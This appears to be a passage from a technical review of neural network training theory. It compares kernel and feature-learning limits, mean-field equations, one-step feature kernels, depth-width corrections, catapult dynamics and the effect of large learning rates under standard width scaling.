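A second theorem in the same paper shows that, under squared loss and gradient flow, the limiting network converges exponentially to the smallest linear map that minimizes the loss. A single matrix trained from zero also converges exponentially to this map, but by a different route. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant made training linear in the weights, while multiplying it by a small one produced a plateau at the start. Because of this plateau, the convergence proof has two phases. The network first escapes the neighbourhood of a stationary point, and then exponential decay begins. A network can therefore have a plateau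 even if it provably converges exponentially or its final solution matches linear regression.

### Following averages instead of weights

In µP, a few averages over neurons are enough to describe how a very wide network trains, without tracking every weight. Dynamical mean-field theory, first developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses, gives equations for these averages. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) applies the theory to linear networks that start from ordinary random weights.

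At training step $t$, each layer has a forward signal $h(t)$, which carries the inputs weighted by the current errors, and a backward signal $g(t)$, which measures how sensitive the output is to each neuron. Both are vectors with one entry per neuron. The theory tracks two kinds of quantity. Correlation functions such as

$$C_h(t,t') = \frac1w\,h(t)\cdot h(t')$$

compare a layer's signal at two different steps. Response functions measure how much a signal at step $t$ would change if something had nudged it at an earlier step $t'$. At large width, these averages no longer depend on the particular random draw, and every neuron in a layer behaves like an independent copy of the same random process. For the middle layers, the forward process is

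$$h(t) = \text{noise}(t) + \sum_{t'<t}\Big[R(t,t') + \eta\,r\,C_h(t,t')\Big]\,g(t').$$

Here $C_h$ and the response function $R$ come from the layer below, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $r$ is a constant that Bordelon and Pehlevan call richness. The network's output contains a factor of $1/r$, so a larger $r$ means a smaller output and more feature learning. The noise comes from the initial weights, and the term with $\eta\,r$ comes from the changes training makes to those weights. The backward signal obeys a similar equation.

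The averages determine how a single neuron behaves and are themselves determined by that behaviour, so solving the theory means finding averages that are consistent with the behaviour they produce. The equations allow the averages to change over time, so the theory can follow nonlinear training. If $r$ goes to zero, the learning term disappears, the features keep their initial statistics, and the network becomes a kernel method.

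In linear networks, we can swap the sums over neurons and over training examples, so the theory can average over random data as well as random weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan let the width, the number of examples and the input dimension grow together in fixed proportions. Their formula for the test error has separate terms for the limited width, the limited data, the noise in the targets, and the error that would remain after averaging many networks.

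The comparison of the two scalings used networks with $L=5$ and widths from a quarter of the input dimension to five times it. Wider networks learned faster in µP but could learn more slowly in the scaling that leads to the kernel limit, because there $r$ falls as $1/\sqrt w$ and the kernel grows less during training. The best learning rate shifted with width in the kernel scaling but stayed roughly the same in µP, so with µP a practitioner could tune it on a small network and use it on a large one. The theory's predictions closely matched the simulations in both cases.

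They also simulated networks with 16 hidden layers and skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Increasing the richness from 1 to 8 sped up training but did not change the initial kernel, so the loss started to fall at the same rate in every case. The two-layer equation above has the same property, since its square root equals $c$ at $u=0$ and has zero slope there. The first few steps of the loss curve therefore cannot show whether a network is lazy or about to learn features.

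The theory keeps the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, so it can describe a plateau whose length does not depend on the width, as at $\gamma=1$, but not one that lengthens with the width. Solving the equations also takes a lot of computation when there are many steps and layers, because the correlations link every step to every earlier one.

### What one step adds to the features

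For a single gradient step, no such system of equations is necessary. Bhandarkar and Hanin found an explicit formula in the same mean-field scaling. They looked at the feature kernel of each hidden layer, which is the inner product of the layer's representations of two inputs, divided by the width. It differs from the tangent kernel, which also involves the backward signals. Before training, every layer of an infinitely wide linear network has the same feature kernel, $x\cdot x'/d$. Let $K_x$ be the table of its values on the $n$ training inputs and let $y$ be the vector of targets. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the feature kernel of hidden layer $\ell$ is

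$$K_x + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K_x\,y\,y^{\top}K_x,\qquad d_\ell = \frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

The added matrix has rank one and points along $K_xy$, the direction in which the inputs best match the targets. It depends on the layer only through $d_\ell$.

| Hidden layer $\ell$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_\ell$ | 1 | 5 | 14 | 30 |

These numbers are the sums of squares $1$, $1+4$, $1+4+9$ and $1+4+9+16$. In the first layer, the representation of an input moves one unit along the backward signal $g$. In the second layer, it moves two units along that layer's own backward signal, one from the change in the layer's weights and one from the first layer's movement. Passing through the random matrix between the two layers also adds one unit in an unrelated random direction, so the squared length is $2^2+1^2=5$. In the third layer, the representation moves three units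 along the backward signal, two in one random direction and one in another, which gives $3^2+2^2+1^2=14$.

In simulations of networks with ten hidden layers, the measured changes approached the predicted direction and size as the width increased from 100 to 5,000.

Bhandarkar and Hanin tested whether features that point towards the targets improve prediction by running ridge regression on the new feature kernel. Ridge regression fits the data while penalizing large coefficients, which shrinks the predictions and makes them less sensitive to noise. They proved that the predictor based on the new features is the old predictor multiplied by a constant of at least 1. One step of feature learning therefore only undoes some of the shrinkage, leaving the sign of every prediction and the ratio between any two predictions unchanged. Without a penalty there is no shrinkage to undo, and the two predictors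 are identical.

Even with a penalty, the step has to be large. The strength of the effect depends on $k=\eta^2d_\ell/d$. In one comparison, $k$ is 10 and the inputs have 5,000 dimensions, which would require a learning rate of about 220 for the first layer's features or about 40 for the fourth layer's. The result covers only a single step, so it doesn't show whether training would remain stable at such rates.

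Whether restoring the predictions helps depends on the data. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is $1+\beta$. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between that direction and the true target direction, $\sigma_y^2$ the variance of the noise in the targets, and $\psi<1$ the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that one-step features beat the best-tuned ridge regression on the original features if

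$$\frac{(1+\beta\psi)^2}{\beta(1+\beta)(1-\psi)^2} \;<\; \frac{\rho^2}{\sigma_y^2} \;<\; \frac{(1+\beta\psi)^3}{\beta(1+\beta)(1-\psi)^3}.$$

With $\psi=0.2$, $\beta=10$ and $\sigma_y^2=1$, the condition holds for cosines between about 0.36 and 0.69. With a much weaker special direction, $\beta=0.25$, the lower bound is about 5.5, which no cosine can reach at that noise level. As $\beta$ grows, the lower bound falls towards $\psi^2/(1-\psi)^2$ and the upper bound rises without limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the advantage can extend beyond this range. The advantage disappears if the inputs vary equally in all directions or if the special direction is unrelated to the target.

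Shrinkage does the most harm along the high-variance direction when that direction carries the signal. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant repairs this harm but also amplifies the noise in all the other directions. Nonlinear networks can improve in other ways. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite work by Jimmy Ba and colleagues (2022) on two-layer nonlinear networks, in which one large step improves prediction even when the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

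### When one layer starts larger than the other

When the layers start at different sizes, smaller initial weights no longer reliably lead to more feature learning, or larger ones to lazier training. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) exactly solved the training of a linear network with a single hidden neuron, for whitened inputs. The network's output is $f(x)=b\,(\mathbf a\cdot x)$, where $\mathbf a$ now holds the neuron's input weights and $b$ is its output weight. If both layers have the same learning rate, training again conserves the difference $b^2-\|\mathbf a\|^2$. The tangent kernel is the sum of $b^2\,x\cdot x'$ and $(\mathbf a\cdot x)(\mathbf a\cdot x')$.

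Kunin and colleagues call an initialization upstream if $b^2 > \|\mathbf a\|^2$, because the earlier layer then learns faster. They call it downstream if $b^2 < \|\mathbf a\|^2$ and balanced if the two quantities are equal.

Suppose there are two whitened inputs and the target is the first input. The loss is 0.5 when the output is zero, and all three initializations give an output that is zero or very close to zero.

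| Start | $b$ | $\mathbf a$ | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 10 | (0, 0) | Error halves in $0.007\,\tau$; kernel changes by about 0.02% |
| Downstream | 0 | (6, 8) | Loss falls to 0.32 within about $0.05\,\tau$, then input weights take about $220\,\tau$ to turn |
| Balanced | 0.01 | (0.006, 0.008) | Plateau; target half learned at about $4.8\,\tau$ |

In the downstream case, the output weight quickly reaches its best value for the current direction of $\mathbf a$. After that, only turning $\mathbf a$ can reduce the loss, and the gradient for $\mathbf a$ is small because $b$ is only about 0.06. The network starts with large weights and its loss first falls exponentially by more than a third, so training looks lazy during this drop, but the kernel later changes completely.

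In the upstream case, training is lazy by the standard of the tangent kernel, since the error decays exponentially and the kernel hardly changes. Usually the representation would hardly change either, but here the task shapes it entirely. The hidden neuron starts with no preference for any input and ends with input weights of about $(0.1, 0)$, so it responds only to the input that matters. This barely changes the kernel because $b^2$ is 10,000 times larger than $\|\mathbf a\|^2$.

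Networks with many neurons and outputs allow the same combination. Lukas Braun and colleagues (2022) found an exact solution for two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs, under the condition that $W_2^{\top}W_2 = W_1W_1^{\top}$ at the start. This makes the layers perfectly balanced and restricts the solution to the feature-learning side. *From Lazy to Rich* extends it to

$$W_2^{\top}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\top} = \lambda I$$

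for any number $\lambda$. Both solutions track a single matrix whose blocks are $W_1^{\top}W_1$, $W_2W_1$ and $W_2W_2^{\top}$. The first block gives the similarity between hidden representations, the second is the function the network computes, and the first and third together determine the tangent kernel. One formula therefore covers the loss, the features and the kernel throughout training.

Near convergence, each mode's remaining error decays at the rate $\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2}/\tau$. For modes of strength 3 and 1, the rates in units of $1/\tau$ are 6 and 2 in a balanced network but about 11.7 and 10.2 when $\lambda=10$. A large imbalance therefore removes the stages by making the rates nearly equal. A larger overall scale has the same effect, because in a wide network with equal layers and squared length $c$, the two-layer equation above is exactly that of a single neuron with imbalance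 $2c$.

When $\lambda$ is large and positive and the task has no more outputs than inputs, the second matrix is close to a rotation multiplied by $\sqrt\lambda$ and hardly changes, so nearly all the learning happens in the first matrix. Every mode is learned exponentially at about the same rate, $\lambda/\tau$. After training, the similarity between the hidden representations of two inputs is approximately $x^{\top}C^{\top}C\,x'/\lambda$, where $C$ is the correlation matrix of the task. Fast exponential learning can therefore produce hidden representations that fully reflect the task.

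*From Lazy to Rich* also shows that a common random initialization approaches this $\lambda$-balanced condition in wide networks, so the solution is less artificial than it looks. But the solution requires the hidden layer to be exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output, so it does not cover a network that widens while its task stays fixed.

Kunin and colleagues conclude that linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced starts, while nonlinear networks can do so from upstream starts. The ReLU kernel may explain the difference. In an upstream start, its larger term depends on which inputs activate each neuron, which is determined by the direction of the neuron's input weights and not their length. When a neuron has small input weights and a large output weight, its input weights change direction quickly. This changes which neurons are active for each input, and therefore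 changes the kernel. In a linear network, the same change in direction leaves that term unchanged.

They confirmed this by training a wide ReLU network to fit a small one. When the overall scale was small, the wide network's neurons lined up with those of the small network from an upstream start but not from a downstream one. In other experiments, upstream starts made the early layers of image networks easier to interpret and let networks learn hierarchical data from fewer examples. Deep linear networks are therefore misleading here, because an upstream start makes them lazy but can speed up feature learning in a ReLU network.

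### Which limit should theorists study?

In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues argue that the kernel limit is "not the right one to study" because the hidden activations for a given input do not change during training. They acknowledge that researchers disagree on what feature learning is, but say it requires at least that these activations change. They add that linearized networks often need far more training examples than real networks and avoid the nonconvex optimization that makes deep learning hard to analyse.

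A network in the kernel limit does not learn features, by a practical test. If its width is extremely large, ridge regression for a new task gives the same predictions on the trained hidden layer as on the untrained one. One defense of kernel models is that layers can move even when the kernel is frozen, and St-Arnaud and colleagues measured a hidden layer that still moved as a whole. But this movement becomes negligible relative to the layer's output as the width grows, so only output weights that grew with the width could pick up the difference.

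The other reply is that a kernel model can have good features without learning them, because the network's architecture supplies them. For example, a convolutional network's tangent kernel already builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. This is a fair defence of kernels as predictors, and the survey itself credits linearized networks with explaining how architecture affects generalization. It also cites evidence that language models stay close to their linearization during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. But features that are present from the start do not develop during training, so this reply does not help a theory meant to explain plateaus and stages.

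The case for the feature-learning limit also has gaps. Changing features are not always useful, as the one-step result shows for inputs without a special direction. They also do not guarantee a plateau, because at $\gamma=1$ a plateau also requires weights that are small relative to the task. Simon and colleagues note that the stage-like learning of deep linear networks often appears in the feature-learning regime when the initialization scale is reduced further. Choosing the initialization scale therefore means choosing both the right power of the width and the constant in front of it. Infinite-width theories often set this constant to 1, but it determines whether the early phases appear.

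The dispute rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Many theorists think of a practical network as a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. If so, a larger network should generally perform better, and the only benefit of finite size should be to save money and time. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute the hypothesis. Bordelon and Pehlevan's simulations agree with it in µP, where wider networks did better throughout training, but fit it less well in the kernel scaling, where extra width could slow learning. This favours the feature-learning limit as the one that finite networks approximate, although the evidence comes from linear networks trained mostly on random data.

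## Depth, width and learning rate in the first training steps

The plateaus in deep linear networks require small initial weights. A network with initial weights of the usual size can also depart from the kernel limit in its first few steps if it is deep relative to its width or its learning rate is large. The theorems behind premise 1 exclude both cases by fixing the depth and limiting the learning rate.

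### How small errors build up over layers

At a finite width, each layer of a random network slightly stretches or shrinks the signal passing through it. *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, a 2026 talk by Mufan Li, calculates the effect for a linear network whose weights preserve the signal's squared length on average. Each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/w$. The factors are independent, so after $L$ layers the mean square of their product is

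$$\Big(1+\frac2w\Big)^L \approx e^{2L/w}.$$

With a width of 1,000, the squared length has a standard deviation of about 4% of its mean after one layer, 14% after ten and 130% after 500. This relative spread shrinks to zero as the width grows at a fixed depth, but not if the depth grows in proportion to the width.

ReLU makes the errors larger because it sets about half of the entries to zero. With the usual initial weight variance of $2/w$, each neuron contributes $2\,\phi(g)^2$ to the squared length, where $g$ is a standard normal variable. This contribution has mean 1 and variance 5, so the exponent becomes $5L/w$.

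The tangent kernel inherits these errors because it adds up products of forward and backward signals. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in a fully connected ReLU network

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]^2} \asymp e^{5L/w},$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. The average kernel gives no hint of this, because their formula for $\mathbb E[K(x,x)]$ does not contain the width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, likewise proved that for ReLU the kernel between an input and itself needs no finite-width correction. For other pairs of inputs, their first-order corrections agree with sampled networks from a width of about 20.

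*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) replaced the unspecified constants with an exact expression for the case where depth and width grow together. The table uses this expression for networks with initial variance $2/w$ and far fewer input dimensions than neurons per layer.

| $L/w$ | Example | Standard deviation of $K(x,x)$ relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
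| 0.01 | $L=10$, $w=1{,}000$ | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | $L=10$, $w=100$ | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | $L=50$, $w=100$ | 2.4 |
| 1 | $L=100$, $w=100$ | 7.4 |

The theory fitted the results well for networks of width 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random initializations for each configuration. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazy at a fixed depth, but it does not help here because it enlarges the kernel and its fluctuations by the same factor.

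Hanin and Nica also calculated how far the kernel moves in one step of gradient descent on a single example. For an input of length about 1 with $d$ dimensions, the average change relative to the average kernel is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{w\,d}\,e^{5L/w}$$

per unit of learning rate. At a fixed depth this falls as $1/w$, the rate that Lee and colleagues measured in their networks. If the entries of the input are of order one instead, the factor $1/d$ disappears. Since the highest stable learning rate falls as $1/L$, the change in one stable step is then of order $(L/w)\,e^{5L/w}$, and the kernel stays nearly fixed only if the network is much wider than it is deep. The network with $L=6$ and a width of 2,048 that followed its linearization so closely meets this condition easily, with $e^{5L/w}\approx1.015$.

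Hanin and Nica's result covers only one training step on one example, and only the kernel between that example and itself. They point out that training becomes numerically unstable unless $L/w$ is fairly small. They conjecture a regime of "weak feature learning", where $L/w$ is small enough for stable training but large enough for the kernel to respond to the data.

The kernel's change in the first step also depends on the initial scale of the weights. Seleznova and Kutyniok found that with an initial variance below $2/w$, the kernel becomes deterministic and its relative change in the first step goes to zero, even when depth grows with width. But the signals shrink from layer to layer. With a variance of $1.8/w$ and 100 layers, the weights' contribution to the kernel is about 0.00003 of what it would be at $2/w$. Above $2/w$, the relative change in the first step grows without limit.

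### Which limit comes first

"Infinitely wide and infinitely deep" is an incomplete description of a plain ReLU network because the factor $e^{5L/w}$ depends on how the width and depth approach infinity. If the width goes to infinity first, the factor is 1 at every depth, and increasing the depth afterwards leads to the fixed kernel that treats all pairs of distinct inputs alike. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the kernel approaches this limit at a rate of $1/L$. If the depth goes to infinity first, the factor grows without bound. If both grow with $L/w=0.1$, the factor stays at about 1.6, and the kernel remains random and keeps changing during training.

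Li analyzed one training step in the proportional limit. The activation functions have to become closer to linear as the network grows, or the signals of different inputs degenerate. With a learning rate proportional to $1/L$, each layer's weight update moves that layer's neurons less than it would under µP, but the effects accumulate across layers into an order-one change in the feature kernel. Li expects the method to extend to any fixed number of steps, but has so far derived only one.

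Residual networks behave differently because each layer only adds a small correction to the vector it receives. Suppose a layer computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Lw}}\,W_\ell\,\phi(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where the entries of $W_\ell$ have variance 1. If $\phi$ is the identity, the random part of the change in squared length has a relative variance of about $4/(Lw)$ per layer. Over $L$ layers this adds up to $4/w$ whatever the depth, whereas the plain linear network gave $2L/w$. A very deep residual network therefore does not need to be wider than a shallow one to have a predictable start.

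Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, proved that at initialization the forward and backward signals of this network approach the same limit whether depth or width grows first, with a mean-square error of order $1/w+1/L$. Backpropagation computes the gradient by sending the errors back through the same matrices that carried the input forward. At initialization, replacing the backward matrices with independent random copies makes a difference of only about $1/w$. After one training step, however, reusing the matrices adds a correction to the features that remains even at infinite width.

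This correction is of order $1/L^2$ in each layer, while the main effect of training is of order $1/L$. Summed over the $L$ layers, the correction is of order $1/L$ and the main effect of order 1. A theory of infinitely deep residual networks can therefore leave the correction out, but a theory of infinitely wide ones with fixed depth has to include it. Yao and colleagues trained networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 with separate initial weights for the backward pass. With the scaling above, these networks trained almost identically to ordinary ones even at moderate depths, but without the factor $1/\sqrt L$ they trained differently.

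Yao and colleagues prove convergence by taking the width to infinity first and then the depth. Their proof covers a fixed number of training steps and assumes that the features at different steps do not become redundant. After 30 passes through CIFAR-10, the gap between finite networks and the limit shrank as either depth or width increased. This suggests that the order of the limits doesn't matter during training either, though there is still no proof for the case where depth and width grow together.

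In some residual networks, depth can even replace width. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, distinguishes two widths: the length $D$ of the vector passed between blocks, and the number $M$ of hidden neurons inside each block. Each block adds the sum of its neurons' outputs divided by $LM$. For fixed $D$, Chizat proved that after a fixed number of steps the network's output differs from its limit by an amount of order

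$$\frac1L+\frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}} .$$

The second term depends on the total number of hidden neurons, $LM$, so it goes to zero as depth grows, even if every block has a single neuron. Each block changes the vector by only about $1/L$, so neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same input and their random neurons average out much as they would within one wide layer. Earlier proofs gave an error term of $1/L+1/\sqrt M$, which is small only when the blocks are wide.

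After 100 steps of gradient descent, the measured errors for $L$ blocks with $M$ neurons each were close to $0.15/L+0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. This formula gives an error of about 0.024 for 100 blocks with one neuron each, and about 0.004 for 100 blocks with 100 neurons each. When $D$ also varies, the second term becomes $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$ for blocks with one hidden layer, with a suitably adjusted output scale. This term is small only when the total number of hidden neurons, $LM$, is much larger than $D$.

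Whether training is lazy at infinite depth also depends on how the block outputs are scaled. If they are multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ that grows slowly enough with the network, the limit is linear in the weights of each block. Chizat notes that the factor $1/\sqrt L$ used by Yao and colleagues also has this effect. The network's features change, but each block responds almost linearly to changes in its own weights. With $\alpha$ fixed, the response stays nonlinear.

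### The catapult effect

Even a shallow, very wide network can leave the kernel limit if its learning rate is too large for linearized training. On squared loss, a fixed-kernel model diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest kernel eigenvalue. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that real networks can still train above this threshold. Their loss rises at first, which shrinks the kernel until training becomes stable.

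They derived the effect in a linear network with one hidden layer. Take a single example, $x=1$ with target 0, and write the output as $f=\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf a/\sqrt w$, where the entries of $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ start with variance 1. The tangent kernel is $K=(\|\mathbf a\|^2+\|\mathbf b\|^2)/w$, which starts near 2. One step of gradient descent subtracts $\eta f\,\mathbf b/\sqrt w$ from $\mathbf a$ and $\eta f\,\mathbf a/\sqrt w$ from $\mathbf b$. Multiplying out the new vectors gives

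$$f_{t+1} = \Big(1-\eta K_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{w}\Big)f_t,\qquad K_{t+1} = K_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{w}\,(\eta K_t-4).$$

These equations are exact. At infinite width, the terms divided by $w$ disappear, so the kernel stays constant and each step multiplies the output by $1-\eta K$.

The equations are easier to read with two new quantities, $k=\eta K$ and $q=\eta^2f^2/w$. They become

$$k_{t+1} = k_t-(4-k_t)\,q_t,\qquad q_{t+1} = (1-k_t+q_t)^2\,q_t .$$

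In a wide network, $q$ starts very small. If $k$ starts below 2, $q$ shrinks and $k$ hardly changes, so training is lazy. If $k$ starts between 2 and 4, $q$ grows until it is large enough to reduce $k$. The loss can go to zero only after $k$ has fallen below 2. If $k$ starts above 4, growth in $q$ increases $k$ further and training diverges.

The table follows a network with a width of 1,000, starting from $f=1$ and $K=2$ with a learning rate of 1.5.

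| Step | Loss | $k=\eta K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 99 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 185 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.21 |

By step 20 the loss is about 0.01. The kernel ends at about 0.12, a sixteenth of its initial value. When the output is zero, this model's sharpness equals its kernel, so training has reached a much flatter minimum than the one nearest the initialization.

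The width $w$ affects the second pair of equations only through the starting value of $q$, which is proportional to $1/w$. While $k$ is close to 3, $q$ quadruples at every step. A network ten times wider therefore needs about 1.7 more steps before $q$ is large enough to reduce the kernel, and in general the number of steps grows as $\log w$. The highest loss grows roughly in proportion to $w$.

A limit taken at a fixed number of steps shows only divergence, because a sufficiently wide network is still in the first phase, when the kernel has not moved and the loss is growing exponentially. Lewkowycz and colleagues instead let the number of steps grow as $\log w$. Capturing the plateau in a two-layer linear network with very small weights requires the same rescaling of time. Adding finite-width corrections to the fixed-kernel solution does not help, because every term in the expansion is about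 equally large by the time the kernel falls.

With many training examples, the error grows fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector and soon lies almost entirely in that direction, where nearly the same equations apply.

The kernel limit also leaves out the catapult effect, an early dynamic that differs from the plateaus of premise 3. In a catapult the kernel starts large and shrinks while the loss rises, whereas near a saddle it starts small and grows while the loss is flat. Evidence of catapults in practical networks is therefore not evidence that those networks spend time near saddles.

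Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for the effect in networks trained on squared loss, including a ReLU network with $L=4$ and a width of 2,048 on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate was below $\eta=2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel, the largest eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Above that rate, it fell below $2/\eta$, though in the residual network it rose first. The loss rose and fell in fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks trained at learning rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, instead of the predicted $4/\lambda_0$, while the maximum rate for a tanh network was closer to the prediction.

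Networks trained for a fixed number of steps reached their best test accuracy at these large learning rates. This comparison favours large rates, because small ones cover less distance in the same number of steps. When the number of steps was adjusted to compensate, the residual network still did best above $2/\lambda_0$, but a convolutional network did equally well at small and large rates.

The departure from linear training can also be temporary. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer and linearized it again after ten steps, when the catapult was over. For learning rates up to about $4/\lambda_0$, the new linear model matched the full network's accuracy.

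### Sharpness in deeper and narrower networks

Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, varied depth, width and learning rate in fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. To make learning rates comparable, they wrote them as $\eta=c/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ now stands for the initial sharpness. In a linearized model with squared loss, the error would start to grow at $c=2$.

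They found four regimes over a whole training run. In the first few steps, the loss and the sharpness can change drastically. The sharpness then stays roughly constant in the second regime, rises steadily in the third, and, on squared loss, hovers around $2/\eta$ in the fourth. The first two regimes are much shorter than the others and stand out only on a logarithmic time axis.

Behavior in the first regime depends on $c$. At low values, both the loss and the sharpness fall. Above a first threshold, the loss rises before falling. Above a second, the sharpness also rises before falling, and above a third, training diverges. The table gives these thresholds for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, where width means the number of channels.

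| Value of $c$ at which | 5 layers, width 512 | 10 layers, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| the loss first rises | 2.82 | 36.75 |
| the sharpness first rises | 5.65 | 39.39 |
| training reaches its upper limit | 17.14 | 48.50 |

In the shallower, wider network, the loss starts to rise at learning rates not far above the theoretical value of 2. In the deeper, narrower one, the loss keeps falling at learning rates up to 18 times that value, and rises only when training is close to diverging. Comparing these two networks doesn't separate the effects of depth and width, because the deeper one has twice the depth and a quarter of the width. In other experiments, Kalra and Barkeshli changed one at a time and averaged over ten random starts. The first threshold rose both with more layers and with fewer neurons per layer.

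The value $c=2$ still has some significance in deep, narrow networks. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the sharpness in the second regime began to drop abruptly once $c$ passed roughly 2, regardless of depth and width. A network can therefore leave the lazy regime and move to a much flatter region without any visible rise in its loss.

The two-layer linear model explains part of this. The first step multiplies the output by $1-k+q$. In a narrow network, $q$ is not small at the start, so it cancels some of the overshoot from a large $k$. Averaged over random starts, the formula for the first step predicts that the loss rises when $k$ is above 2 in a very wide network and above about 2.4 in a network of width 2. This shift is much smaller than the one in the convolutional networks, and the model does not cover depth.

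It does correctly predict that the shift depends on the initial output, because $q$ is proportional to $f^2$. When Kalra and Barkeshli made the initial output zero, either by subtracting it or by setting the last layer's weights to zero, the first threshold no longer depended on depth or width. The paired neurons in the proofs of Zhu and of Hu and colleagues also cancel the initial output, so this effect should not appear in the networks those theorems cover.

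Kalra and Barkeshli calculated the loss along the straight line between the weights before and after the catapult. For moderate learning rates, the loss on this line never exceeded its initial value, so the network did not cross a ridge into a different valley, as the name "catapult" suggests. A barrier appeared only at learning rates where the sharpness also rose at first.

Kalra and Barkeshli could not separate systematic changes from random fluctuations in fully connected networks with a depth-to-width ratio above about $1/16$, where the fluctuations dominated. By Seleznova and Kutyniok's formula, the kernel at that ratio already varies by about half its mean from one random start to the next. The deeper network in the table has a ratio of 0.08, which is above $1/16$, but the boundary depends on the architecture and may be higher for convolutional networks. Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments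 used plain stochastic gradient descent and no normalization layers, although most practical networks have these layers. With cross-entropy loss, the measurements were noisier and the loss first rose at $c\approx4$ or higher, even in wide networks.

### Why ordinary networks tolerate large learning rates

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) tested whether catapults and depth corrections explain why practical networks train well at learning rates that infinite-width theory rules out. They used the most common setup, in which each weight's initial variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron and all layers share one learning rate. The theory predicts that the learning rate must then shrink as $1/w$, and that the features stop changing as the width $w$ grows. In practice, the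 best learning rate often shrinks only about as fast as $1/\sqrt w$, and the features do change.

Finite-width effects were not enough to account for the gap between theory and practice. The gap was larger in networks with $L=2$ trained for a single pass through the data. It should have been smallest in such shallow, briefly trained networks if it came from errors accumulating over many layers or passes. Another proposed explanation was that weight updates gradually lose their alignment with the signals they act on, which would make large updates less harmful. In transformers, this alignment did weaken during training, but by nearly the same amount at every width, even after about 2,000 batches.

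The catapult effect does not explain a largest usable learning rate that scales as $1/\sqrt w$. In the common setup, the kernel of the two-layer linear model is about $w$ instead of 2, so the catapult range is roughly $2/w<\eta<4/w$. Catapults double the largest usable learning rate, or multiply it by about six if the estimate for ReLU networks applies, but that rate still falls as $1/w$. At a width of 10,000, $1/\sqrt w$ is 100 times as large as $1/w$.

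Haas and colleagues trace the tolerance for large learning rates to the loss function. If the learning rate is proportional to $w^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the outputs after one step grow as $w^{1-\alpha}$, so they diverge as the width $w$ goes to infinity. Under squared loss, huge outputs produce huge gradients and training breaks down. Cross-entropy converts the outputs to probabilities between 0 and 1, so the error signal stays bounded however large the outputs become, and the gradients and hidden features remain stable. Haas and colleagues call this controlled divergence.

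At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the largest learning rate this regime allows, the features in all hidden layers of a deep network keep changing even at infinite width. In experiments on images and text with different optimizers, fully connected networks and small language models showed controlled divergence under cross-entropy but not under squared loss. An ordinary classifier or language model that learns features at a large width can therefore still be close to an infinite-width limit. That limit differs from the kernel limit in its learning rate and loss function, and it does not require µP or unusually small initial weights.

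## How well wide-network theory tracks the early training of practical networks

Premise 4 says that the networks people use resemble deep linear networks in relevant ways. Good evidence, at least for image classifiers, supports the weaker reading, that their kernels change substantially early in training. The evidence is patchy for the stronger reading, that they stall near saddles and learn modes one at a time, and several common training practices make such evidence hard to collect.

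### Wide networks that follow their linearization

The best evidence for the kernel limit comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained finite networks alongside their linearized versions. The three cases below all used squared loss.

| Network | Width | Training set | Method | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $L=6$ | 2,048 | 256 images from two CIFAR-10 classes | Full gradient descent | 0.01 |
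| Tanh, $L=4$ | 8,192 | 128 examples | Full gradient descent | 0.5 |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Batches of 8, with momentum | 1.0 |

The ReLU network matched its linearization even in how individual weights changed during training. Across 100 copies of the tanh network trained from different random starts, the mean and spread of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout. The residual network is the most impressive case because it is a practical design and was trained on a full dataset.

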